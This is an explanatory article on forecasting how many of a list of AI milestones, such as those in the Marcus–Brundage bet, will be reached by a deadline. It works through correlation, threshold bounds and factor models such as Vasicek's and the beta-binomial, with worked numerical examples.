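# Forecasting how many AI milestones will be reached by a date when capabilities are correlated

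## What a "most of these tasks by a date" question asks

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) turn on a count: whether AI will manage most of the tasks on a list by a given date. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left the AI company OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress, made a bet of this kind. They agreed on ten tasks, a threshold of eight and a deadline at the end of 2027. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by then, in the judgement of a panel, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If they can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. The tasks, shortened from the list by Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, are these:

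1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times length and quality, without obvious made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
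5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, on the same condition.
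10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that software can check.

The first four tasks on the list are things one might expect of ordinary adults, the next two need an expert, and the last four are at the limit of what the most proficient humans do. Brundage can win with up to two failures, so even if AI does all of the first six tasks, he still needs two of the last four. If AI fails at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, the count cannot exceed seven and he loses. A reader who commented under the bet singled out those three as close to superintelligence and thought Marcus had got a good deal.

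Under the bet's terms, the tasks should not need ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. The judges are to consider what is technically feasible at modest cost, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task as a guide, so a task can count even if nobody has built a product for it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the bet to depend on robotics. They also softened the tenth task after a discussion between Daniel Litt, a mathematician who had raised concerns about its structure, and Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had first framed it. The revised test would use 20 papers whose proofs rest on already formalised mathematics, and success would require all 20.

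### What the stakes reveal

Let p be the probability that AI does at least eight of the tasks. Brundage gains $2,000 with probability p and loses $20,000 with probability 1 − p. He breaks even when 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. His side makes sense as a wager only for someone who thinks p is higher than that.

Marcus's side is favourable at any probability below 91%. Anyone who put the chance at 5%, or even at 85%, should be glad to take it, so his acceptance is weak evidence of what he believes. Marcus and Brundage added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

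Even for Brundage, the 91% is only a rough guide. Both men pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet decides who chooses the charities. Brundage stands to gain control of Marcus's $2,000 donation or lose control of his own $20,000 donation. The ratio is the same, but choosing where a donation goes is a weaker incentive than keeping the money, and the two described the bet's purpose as contributing to public discussion. On the public forecasting platform Metaculus, 54 participants in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave him a 17% chance, far below 91%.

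### Why forecasters use lists

Forecasters used lists of tasks before this bet. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists tasks from an expert survey of that year, including translating a text in a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document. Concrete tasks are attractive because people can later agree on whether AI has done them. That is much harder with a term like "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means a machine with the breadth and flexibility of a human mind.

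However, one concrete task is too narrow to represent that breadth. In his 2022 open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus quoted the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl as saying that the mind has many parts that work in different ways. He then offered to bet Musk that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by 2029. If AI managed only one or two, he wrote, "we can't very well say we have nailed the general part". All of those tasks except the cooking reappear in the bet with Brundage.

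Later attempts to measure general ability rest on the same idea. In *A Definition of AGI*, whose many co-authors include Marcus, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divided general intelligence into ten equally weighted domains because human cognition is not a single capability. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, scored 57% overall. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, so a mathematics test alone would have been badly misleading. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) likewise proposed ten cognitive faculties and a broad suite of tasks. They hypothesised that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

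These are lists of faculties, while the bet is a list of achievements, each of which may draw on several faculties. If weak memory makes it hard to follow a long novel, it may also make it hard to keep 10,000 lines of code consistent, so a single improvement in memory could bring both tasks within reach.

### Two tasks, taken together

Forecasting a count requires a few ideas from probability, which two of the ten tasks are enough to show: the Pulitzer-calibre books and the Oscar-calibre screenplays. Each is a milestone, a stated achievement that someone can judge reached or not reached by a date. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives the books a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and the screenplays 40%. These chances, each for one milestone taken alone, are called component probabilities.

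The joint probability is the chance of a given combination, such as both milestones. Getting to it requires a conditional probability, here the chance of the screenplays given that AI has managed the books. The rule is

P(books and screenplays) = P(books) × P(screenplays, given books).

If the two milestones are independent, learning that AI has reached one doesn't change the chance of the other. The conditional probability is then still 40%, and the joint probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Independence is hard to believe here, since both tasks demand long, original and well-made stories. Suppose the forecaster would raise the chance of the screenplays to 70% on learning that AI had written the books. The joint probability is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. The overall chance of the screenplays is still 40%, so the chance of getting the screenplays without the books is the remaining 5%. Since the chance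 of no books is 50%, the chance of the screenplays given no books is 5/50, or 10%.

This conditional probability may be higher simply because success with the books is evidence that AI as a whole has moved faster than expected, even if neither achievement causes the other. An unobserved quantity that raises or lowers the chance of many milestones at once, such as the overall pace of AI progress, is called a common factor. Answering conditional questions is also a distinct skill. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) contrasts asking whether the Democrats will win an election with asking how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. He reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

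Dependence is the general word for any relation by which the outcome of one milestone changes the chance of another. Correlation puts a number on it. For two yes-or-no events A and B,

correlation = [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))].

The numerator is the joint probability minus what it would be if the milestones were independent. In the example it is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, and dividing by about 0.245 gives a correlation of 0.61. Correlations range from −1 to 1, but the probabilities of the individual events can narrow that range. Here, the chance of reaching both milestones can't exceed 40%, the chance of reaching the less likely one, so the correlation can't exceed about 0.82.

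What matters for a bet on a total is the count distribution, the probabilities of reaching exactly none, one, two and so on.

| Milestones reached | If independent | If the books raise the screenplays to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 45% |
| Exactly one | 50% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 35% |
| Average count | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The average count is the same in both columns because it is the sum of the milestones' probabilities (0.5 + 0.4), however the milestones are related. The dependence moves probability from reaching exactly one milestone to reaching none or both. A forecaster who gives five predictions 80% each can therefore expect four to come true on average, but those probabilities alone don't determine how often all five will come true, or only one.

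### All, at least one, at least k

A list of n milestones supports three forms of question, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

An all-of-n question requires every milestone to be reached. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a Metaculus question, asks for the date when a single system meets a set of criteria, including a Turing test and a school mathematics exam. One hard criterion is enough to delay that date. The tenth task of the Marcus–Brundage bet has the same structure within a single milestone, because it requires 20 proofs out of 20.

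An at-least-one question about failures is an all-of-n question about successes with the answer reversed. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of the following year. Marcus, in *superhuman agi is not nigh*, took this to mean that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do, and offered to bet $1 million against it. He pointed out that to win, he would need to show only one piece of such work that the best humans can do and AI cannot. He named fourteen candidates, some of them physical, and conceded that he might be wrong about a few. He could be wrong about most of them and still win, because a single failure by AI would be enough to refute the claim.

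In the table above, the chance of reaching both milestones rises from 20% if they are independent to 35% with the stronger link, while the chance of reaching at least one falls from 70% to 55%. Each milestone's own probability does not change.

The Marcus–Brundage bet is of the third kind, a threshold question, which resolves yes if AI reaches at least k of the n milestones. All-of-n and at-least-one questions are the extreme cases, where k equals n and 1. The threshold affects which milestones matter most. If it is low, the forecast is vulnerable to mistakes about the easiest milestones, whereas a threshold of eight out of ten also depends on many of the hard ones. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered in 2022 to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven listed events would occur by the start of 2026, so their opponents needed any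 two. The list included a robot that reliably puts away the dishes and a Tesla that drives itself with very few serious mistakes, but also high scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years early. In his retrospective, Barnett blamed individual items and wrote that people who knew the tests could probably have seen that the predictions were poor.

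### From a list to a joint forecast

Careful wording makes each milestone easier to judge, but it does not give a forecast of the total. Ten milestones can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and Brundage wins in 56 of them: 45 with exactly eight successes, 10 with nine and 1 with all ten. His chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of those 56 combinations. The ten individual probabilities, even if accurate, determine the expected number of successes but not how probability is divided among the 1,024 combinations.

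Next to its question on the bet, Metaculus listed a 99% chance that AI will read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, a 90% chance that it will convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form, and a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements will happen. The last figure can't be calculated from the other two alone, because it also depends on forecasts for the remaining achievements and on how the achievements are correlated. Forecasters can also estimate the total directly, without forecasting each task. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus did this when he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

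Much of the available evidence on how AI abilities are correlated comes from benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some wider ability. GSM8K, for example, represents multi-step mathematical reasoning through school word problems, scored by exact match with the right answer. One model's scores on different benchmarks may be related because the tasks share general requirements, such as following instructions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two broader explanations. A single underlying ability may govern performance on tasks that look unrelated, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. The scores look roughly the same either way, but the implications for a list of milestones differ. An advance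 in a single underlying ability could bring several milestones within reach together, whereas separate abilities each need their own work and improve together only while developers keep funding all of them.

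## How dependence between milestones changes the answer

Suppose AI has a 50% chance of reaching each of ten milestones by the deadline, and we want to know how likely it is to reach at least eight. Real lists mix easy and hard tasks, but keeping the probabilities equal and fixed here means that only dependence between the milestones can change the answer.

Suppose each of ten milestones has a 50% chance of being reached by the date. If they are independent, all 1,024 combinations of outcomes are equally likely. Eight or more milestones are reached in 56 of them, so the chance of reaching at least eight is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. If the milestones are perfectly correlated, either all ten are reached or none are, and the chance of reaching at least eight is 50%.

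In an intermediate case, the milestones have a latent correlation of 0.5, which is the correlation between the continuous quantities assumed to lie behind the yes-or-no outcomes. Every count from 0 to 10 is then equally likely. Three of these eleven counts (8, 9 and 10) are high enough, so the chance is 3/11, or about 27%.

Every count from zero to ten is equally likely, for the following reason. Suppose the pace of AI progress is a random number between 0 and 1, and each milestone has a difficulty drawn separately from the same range. AI reaches a milestone if the pace exceeds its difficulty. The pace is equally likely to have any rank among these eleven numbers, and its rank determines the count. If it is the lowest, AI reaches no milestones, and if it is the highest, AI reaches all ten.

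The probability that AI reaches all ten milestones is even more sensitive to dependence. It is 0.1% if the milestones are independent, 9% with the latent correlation of 0.5, and 50% if AI reaches either all of them or none.

### The average stays put, the spread does not

Dependence between milestones doesn't change the expected number reached, because that number is the sum of their individual probabilities. For ten milestones that each have a 50% chance, it is 10 × 0.5 = 5.

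The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected count, does depend on how the milestones are related:

variance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ [P(i and j) − pᵢpⱼ],

where the second sum runs over all pairs of milestones. The term in square brackets is the numerator of the correlation formula, so it is zero for a pair of independent milestones. If all n milestones have the same probability p and every pair of outcomes has the same correlation r, the formula reduces to

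variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

In the example, the variance is 2.5 × (1 + 9r), where r is the correlation between outcomes. If the milestones are independent, the variance is 2.5 and the standard deviation (its square root) is 1.6 milestones. A latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an outcome correlation of 1/3, which gives a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2. If either all the milestones are reached or none are, r is 1 and the standard deviation is 5. Because the formula multiplies r by n − 1, weak correlations matter more on longer lists. With ten milestones, an outcome correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the variance.

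Negative correlation is much more limited than positive correlation. A variance can't be negative, so r can't be below −1/(n − 1), a limit that *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) derives for any variables that share a common correlation. For ten milestones, the limit is −0.11. Milestones that compete for the same computing power might be negatively correlated, but ten of them can't all have strong negative correlations with one another. At the limit, exactly five milestones in the example are always reached, so the chance of reaching eight is zero.

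### Gains at some thresholds are losses at others

The larger spread makes high counts more likely, but it makes low counts more likely too. Here is the chance of reaching each threshold when every milestone has a 50% chance:

| At least | Independent | Latent correlation 0.5 | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 81.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 72.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 63.6% | 50% |
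| 5 | 62.3% | 54.5% | 50% |
| 6 | 37.7% | 45.5% | 50% |
| 7 | 17.2% | 36.4% | 50% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 27.3% | 50% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 18.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% |

Dependence raises the chance of reaching each threshold from six upwards and lowers it for each threshold from five downwards. Each column adds up to 500%, or 5, which is the expected count. A count of seven passes seven of the thresholds, so adding up the chances of passing each one gives the average count. Since dependence can't change that average, any increases at some thresholds must be offset by decreases at others. Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, proves this for engineering systems that work as long as at least k of their n components do, which is mathematically the same problem.

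### When dependence makes eight of ten less likely

It would be a mistake to conclude from the example that correlation always helps a forecast of eight out of ten. Keep the threshold at eight and raise the component probabilities:

| Chance of each milestone | Independent | Latent correlation 0.5 | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 27% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 69% | 80% |
| 85% | 82% | 77% | 85% |
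| 90% | 93% | 86% | 90% |

When each milestone has a 90% chance of being reached, assuming independence gives the highest answer of the three. The expected number of failures is only one, and three or more independent failures rarely happen together. A common factor makes three or more failures more likely, because a slow few years for AI would hold back many milestones at once.

The last two rows also show that stronger dependence can have a smaller effect, or the opposite one. At 90%, moderate correlation lowers the answer more than complete dependence does. Under complete dependence, all the failures occur in the same 10% of cases. With a latent correlation of 0.5, failures are less concentrated, but three or more still occur together about 14% of the time, which is enough to miss the threshold. At 85%, moderate dependence lowers the answer and complete dependence raises it. The probability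 at which dependence stops raising the answer therefore varies with its strength. For complete dependence it is about 87%, where the answer is the same as under independence, while for a latent correlation of 0.5 it is only a little above 80%.

A more careful rule of thumb is that dependence raises the chance of reaching the threshold when the threshold exceeds the expected count, and lowers it when the threshold is below the expected count. This works in the first table, but it isn't exact either. At 85% each, the expected count is 8.5, already above the threshold of eight, but complete dependence still raises the chance from 82% to 85%. The rule also fails in the opposite direction. With ten milestones at 5% each and a threshold of one, the threshold exceeds the expected count of 0.5, but the chance falls from 40% if the milestones are independent to 5% if they are completely dependent.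 The mean and the threshold alone don't determine the direction, because it depends on how much probability moves across the threshold, and therefore on the whole shape of the count distribution.

Dependence between milestones can be enough to reverse a decision. Brundage's side of the bet with Marcus breaks even at about a 91% chance of winning. For someone who gave each of the ten tasks a 90% chance, that side would have a 93% chance of winning if the tasks were independent, so the bet would be favourable. With a latent correlation of 0.5, the chance would fall to 86%, and the same person should decline the bet.

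### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

A forecaster could try to settle the matter by estimating the correlation of every pair of milestones. Even that would not determine the answer. Return to the 50% milestones and suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a single coin flip settles all ten, and a two-in-three chance that each gets its own flip. The correlation between any two outcomes is 1/3, exactly as with the latent correlation of 0.5. But the chance of at least eight is now

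1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 5.5% = 20%,

rather than 27%. The chance of all ten, meanwhile, is 17% rather than 9%. These two forecasts agree on every single milestone, every pair and even every group of three. They part only at groups of four, where the chance that all four succeed is 20.8% with the coin flips and 20% with the latent correlation.

Torrado considers a comparable case, in which systems of five components gain a link among groups of four without any change in how any two components are related. A positive link makes it more likely that all five components work and less likely that at least one does. The probability that at least two, three or four work can rise or fall, depending on how reliable the components are. These probabilities change by at most about two percentage points, but the models in that example allow only weak dependence.

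Even when every pair of milestones is uncorrelated, the chance of reaching a given number of them can vary widely. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, derive the highest possible chance of reaching a threshold when every pair of events is independent but larger groups need not be. For at least eight of ten milestones, each with a 50% chance, the maximum is 5/24, or 20.8%, nearly four times the chance under full independence. One distribution that achieves this has exactly four successes 62.5% of the time, five 16.7% of the time and eight 20.8% of the time. Its mean and variance match those of ten independent coin flips. The chance of at least eight can also be zero, for instance if the count is three or seven with probability 31.25% each and five otherwise.

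If ten milestones are interchangeable, so that only the number of successes matters and not which ones they are, ten probabilities are enough to determine the distribution of the count: the chance that one given milestone succeeds, that two given milestones both succeed, and so on up to all ten. *Markov counting models for correlated binary responses* (2013) describes how to build the count distribution from these. Without that symmetry, a forecaster would need over a thousand joint probabilities. That is too many to estimate by hand, so the forecaster has to assume some model of the dependence, and the assumption affects the answer.

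Pairwise estimates can also contradict each other. Padmanabhan and Natarajan (2019), in *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables*, give the example of three events with a 50% chance each, no two of which can happen together. This is possible for any two of the events, since one could happen exactly when the other does not, but it is impossible for all three because their probabilities would add up to 150%.

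### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even if a forecaster doesn't know how the milestones depend on each other, their individual probabilities limit the possible answers. The expected count must be at least 8 × P(at least eight), because outcomes with eight or more milestones contribute at least that much to it. In the example the expected count is 5, so the chance of reaching at least eight can't exceed 5/8, or 62.5%.

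The maximum chance of reaching at least eight milestones is 62.5%, higher than the 50% from complete dependence. When all ten milestones succeed together, two of the successes are more than the threshold needs. The maximum occurs if exactly eight succeed 62.5% of the time, with every set of eight equally likely, and none succeed otherwise. Each milestone still has a 50% chance (0.625 × 0.8), and the correlation between any two outcomes is only 0.56. There is no obvious reason for AI progress to stop at exactly eight milestones, so the figure is useful mainly as an upper limit.

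The lower limit comes from applying the same argument to failures. Missing a threshold of k requires at least n − k + 1 failures, and the expected number of failures is n(1 − p). For n milestones with equal probability p, the two limits are

max(0, (np − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)) ≤ P(at least k) ≤ min(1, np/k).

In the example, the lower limit is zero. For ten milestones that are each 90% likely, the chance of reaching at least eight could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. It is 67% if exactly three milestones fail in a third of cases and none fail in the rest, and 100% if exactly one fails in every case.

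For all-of-n and at-least-one questions, the corresponding limits are known as the Fréchet bounds. They apply to unequal probabilities too:

max(0, Σpᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ the smallest pᵢ,

the largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, Σpᵢ).

The chance of reaching all the milestones can't exceed the chance of reaching the least likely one, and the chance of reaching at least one can't be lower than the chance of reaching the most likely one. In the example, the chance of reaching all ten is therefore between 0 and 50%, and the chance of reaching at least one is between 50% and 100%. When the milestones are equally likely, as they are here, complete dependence gives the highest possible chance of reaching all ten and the lowest possible chance of reaching at least one.

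### Unequal probabilities

When the milestones are independent but have different probabilities, the count follows what statisticians call the Poisson binomial distribution. The ordinary binomial distribution, which gave the 5.5%, is the special case in which the probabilities are equal. To find the chance of exactly j successes, multiply out the probability of every combination with j successes and add the results:

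If the milestones are independent and milestone i has probability pᵢ of being reached by the date, the probability that exactly j milestones are reached is:

P(exactly j) = Σ over sets A of j milestones [Π pᵢ for i in A × Π (1 − pᵢ) for i not in A].

The distribution is easier to calculate by adding the milestones one at a time. When a milestone with probability p is added, the new chance of j successes is the old chance of j multiplied by (1 − p), plus the old chance of j − 1 multiplied by p. For the books and the screenplays, the chances of zero, one and two successes under independence were 30%, 50% and 20%. If the Nobel-calibre discoveries are then added at, say, 10%, the chance of exactly two successes becomes 20% × 0.9 + 50% × 0.1 = 23%, and the chance of all three is 20% × 0.1 = 2%. Ten such steps give the whole distribution for a list of ten.

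A tempting shortcut is to average the probabilities and use the ordinary binomial. The average count comes out right, but the spread is too large. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the variance as

np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average probability, so any differences between the milestones reduce it. They also describe a result of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, that for a given expected count, equal probabilities produce the most spread-out distribution. Suppose five milestones have a 90% chance and five have 10%. The average is still 50% and the expected count is still 5, but the variance falls from 2.5 to 0.9. The chance of at least eight falls from 5.5% to 0.5%.

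Dependence can change the answer less on such a list. The milestones come closest to all succeeding or all failing together when AI reaches them in a fixed order, from most to least likely. The chance of at least eight is then the probability of the eighth most likely milestone, here 10% rather than 50%. The upper limit under any dependence is also lower. Even if all five easy milestones succeed, AI needs three of the hard ones, and their expected number of successes is 0.5, so the chance can't exceed 0.5/3, or 17%. In general, if any t of the milestones are assumed to succeed (with t less than k), reaching k takes at least k − t of the rest, so the chance can't exceed the expected number of successes among the rest divided by k − t. Padmanabhan and Natarajan give the lowest of these bounds as the exact upper limit, and credit it to work by Rüger in 1978 and Morgenstern in 1980.

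The same reasoning limits Brundage's chance of winning his bet with Marcus. He needs at least two of the last four tasks, so his chance is at most half the sum of their probabilities, however the tasks are correlated. Anyone who puts his chance at 91% must therefore give those four tasks probabilities that add up to at least 1.82. Even if the conversion of proofs is certain, the probabilities for the books, the screenplays and the discoveries must add up to at least 0.82.

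## Models for turning single forecasts into a joint forecast

Most practical models of a joint forecast assume that the milestones depend on a common factor, such as the pace of AI progress, and are independent at any given pace. This makes it easy to calculate the distribution of the number of milestones reached at each pace. The forecaster then averages over the paces that seem possible. The models differ mainly in how they describe the common factor.

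### Scenario mixtures

The simplest description is a short list of scenarios. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each scenario, such as slow, middling or fast progress, a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.
2. Give each milestone a chance within each scenario.
3. Within each scenario, treat the milestones as independent and build the count distribution by adding them one at a time.
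4. Average the resulting distributions, weighting each by its scenario's probability.

Surveys can supply the scenario probabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts and others which of three scenarios would best match AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave a probability of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid.

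Suppose a forecaster uses these weights and gives each of two milestones a 5% chance in the slow scenario, 30% in the moderate one and 90% in the rapid one. Each milestone's component probability is the weighted average, 29%. If the forecaster treats the milestones as independent within each scenario, the chance of both is 0.386 × 0.05² + 0.474 × 0.30² + 0.140 × 0.90² = 15.7%, nearly twice the 8.3% that overall independence would give. The correlation between the outcomes is 0.36, entirely because both chances rise together from the slow scenario to the rapid one.

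In this model the component probabilities are outputs. A forecaster who already has a component probability from elsewhere needs to check that it agrees with the weighted average, and revise one of them if it does not. Karger and colleagues ran such checks on their respondents' economic forecasts and invited people with inconsistent answers to change them.

A milestone can appear in a scenario's description and still have a probability below 100% in that scenario's column. The rapid scenario, for example, includes AI that writes Pulitzer-calibre books. But respondents chose the best overall match, and the survey told them that progress might be slow in some abilities and rapid in others. AI could therefore fail to write such books in a world that still fits the rapid description best.

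The third step is the weak point because a scenario covers a range of paces, and milestones remain dependent within that range. If ten milestones each have a 50% chance in the moderate scenario, treating them as independent gives a 5.5% chance of reaching at least eight. But if that scenario is an even mix of a slower version, in which each milestone has a 30% chance, and a faster one, in which each has a 70% chance, the chance of reaching at least eight is 19%. A slow scenario can also combine very different paces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four classes of scenario for 2030 developed by the OECD, and in the lowest class AI capabilities stay largely unchanged. A forecaster who includes that possibility in a "slow" scenario is averaging a stall with several years of steady gains. Adding scenarios helps, but the forecaster then has to estimate the chance of every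 milestone in each new one.

### The one-factor Gaussian model

The number of scenarios can grow without limit if a formula supplies the chances. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, derived such a formula for bank loans, which tend to default together in a bad economy. To apply it to AI, replace the loans with milestones and the state of the economy with the pace of AI progress. Each milestone i then has a hidden score

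Xᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ,

where Z is the common factor and εᵢ covers everything specific to that milestone. Z and all the εᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep the variance of each score at 1 and make the correlation between any two scores equal to ρ, the latent correlation. AI reaches the milestone if its score exceeds a cutoff, which the forecaster sets so that the overall chance equals the component probability p.

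If the common factor takes the value z, the chance of reaching the milestone is

P(reached, given z) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ z) / √(1 − ρ) ).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the bell curve lies below 1.28. The term √ρ z raises the chance when the pace is fast and lowers it when the pace is slow. Dividing by √(1 − ρ), the standard deviation of the milestone's specific part, returns the result to the standard scale. Vasicek's version has a minus sign before √ρ z because loans default when the economy does badly.

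With a latent correlation of 0.5, the formula gives these chances:

| Component probability | Slow pace (z = −1) | Median pace (z = 0) | Fast pace (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 21% |
| 50% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 79% | 96.5% | 99.8% |

A milestone forecast at 10% has little chance of being reached by the date if AI progresses at the median pace. Most of the 10% comes from the possibility that AI progresses unusually fast, which would also make the other unlikely milestones more likely.

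The inputs are the component probabilities and ρ. A computer can work through a few hundred values of z, build the count distribution at each one and average the results with weights from the bell curve. Vasicek himself explains the method as averaging over scenarios for the economy. When all n milestones have the same component probability, the calculation reduces to a formula that appears, for loans, in the lecture slides *Models for Default Correlation*:

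P(exactly j) = ∫ C(n, j) p(z)ʲ (1 − p(z))ⁿ⁻ʲ φ(z) dz,

where p(z) is the conditional chance above, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j milestones from n, and φ is the height of the bell curve.

If ten milestones each have a 50% chance and the latent correlation is 0.5, the formula again makes every count from 0 to 10 equally likely. Because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero and √ρ equals √(1 − ρ), the chance shared by all the milestones, q, is Φ(z). Since z has a standard normal distribution, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, like the random pace in the earlier explanation of this case.

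Vasicek shows that, for a large group of equally likely events, the distribution of the share that happens has a single peak when the latent correlation ρ is below 0.5 and is U-shaped when ρ is above 0.5. So a forecaster who uses a ρ of 0.7 for a long list of 50% milestones is implying that AI is more likely to reach nearly all or hardly any of them than about half. A forecaster who finds that implausible would need a lower ρ.

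The gap between the latent correlation ρ and the correlation between outcomes depends on each milestone's probability. When ρ is 0.5, the outcome correlation is 1/3 for two 50% milestones, but 0.25 for two 10% milestones or two 90% milestones. Using an observed outcome correlation as ρ would therefore understate the dependence.

A normal distribution is a poor substitute for the full calculation, even with the right mean and variance. In Vasicek's example, a lender holds a large portfolio of loans with a 1% default rate and a latent correlation of 0.4. To keep its own chance of default at one in a thousand, the lender needs capital equal to 11 times the standard deviation of the portfolio's loss. If the loss were normally distributed, 3.1 times would be enough.

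### The beta-binomial

A forecaster who doesn't need a separate probability for each milestone can skip the hidden scores. The beta-binomial model describes the shared chance q directly with a beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, set its shape between 0 and 1. The component probability p is a/(a + b), and the outcome correlation r is 1/(a + b + 1). For a given p and r, a = p(1/r − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/r − 1).

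The model has a convenient step-by-step form. If AI has reached s of the first m milestones on the list, the chance that it reaches the next one is

(a + s)/(a + b + m).

In the beta-binomial model with a = b = 1, AI has a 1/2 chance of reaching the first milestone, a 2/3 chance of reaching the second if it reached the first, a 3/4 chance of reaching the third if it reached both, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 1/11 chance of reaching all ten, the same as in the one-factor model. The two models agree exactly in this case and closely in others. For ten milestones with a 90% chance each and an outcome correlation of 0.25, the beta-binomial model gives an 85% chance of reaching at least eight, and the one-factor model gives 86%.

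This simple model assumes that every milestone has the same probability and every pair has the same correlation. A list that ranges from writing obituaries to making Nobel-calibre discoveries requires the factor model instead.

### When one factor is too few

A single pace of progress may not describe AI well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted one capability number to each of 179 models and found that it predicted most benchmark scores well. However, some Anthropic models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, while some Google models showed the reverse. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index.

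Milestones could also be grouped by how easily people can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts much faster progress on software tasks that are easy to verify. It expects that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of such tasks that would take people years or even decades. The Marcus–Brundage list includes milestones that are easy to check and others that are harder, since software can quickly verify a formalised proof but a person has to read a novel to judge it.

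A second layer of factors can represent such groups:

Xᵢ = √g G + √h H + √(1 − g − h) εᵢ,

where G affects every milestone and H affects only the milestones in one group, such as digital or physical tasks. Each group has its own H. Two milestones in the same group have a latent correlation of g + h, while two in different groups have only g.

A list might contain five digital and five physical milestones, each with a 50% chance of being reached, with a latent correlation of 0.5 within each group and zero between the groups. AI is then equally likely to reach any number from 0 to 5 in each group, so all 36 pairs of counts are equally likely. Six of those pairs add up to at least eight, so the chance of reaching at least eight of the ten milestones is 17%. If the latent correlation were 0.5 across the whole list, the chance would be 27%.

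Still, a single factor can often be enough if its correlation is the right average. The outcome correlation in this example averages 0.15 across all 45 pairs, and a beta-binomial with that correlation also gives 17%. Vasicek reports a similar result for a bank's portfolio of 479 loans. A colleague simulated the portfolio's losses with fourteen factors, and the one-factor formula fitted the tail of the results reasonably well.

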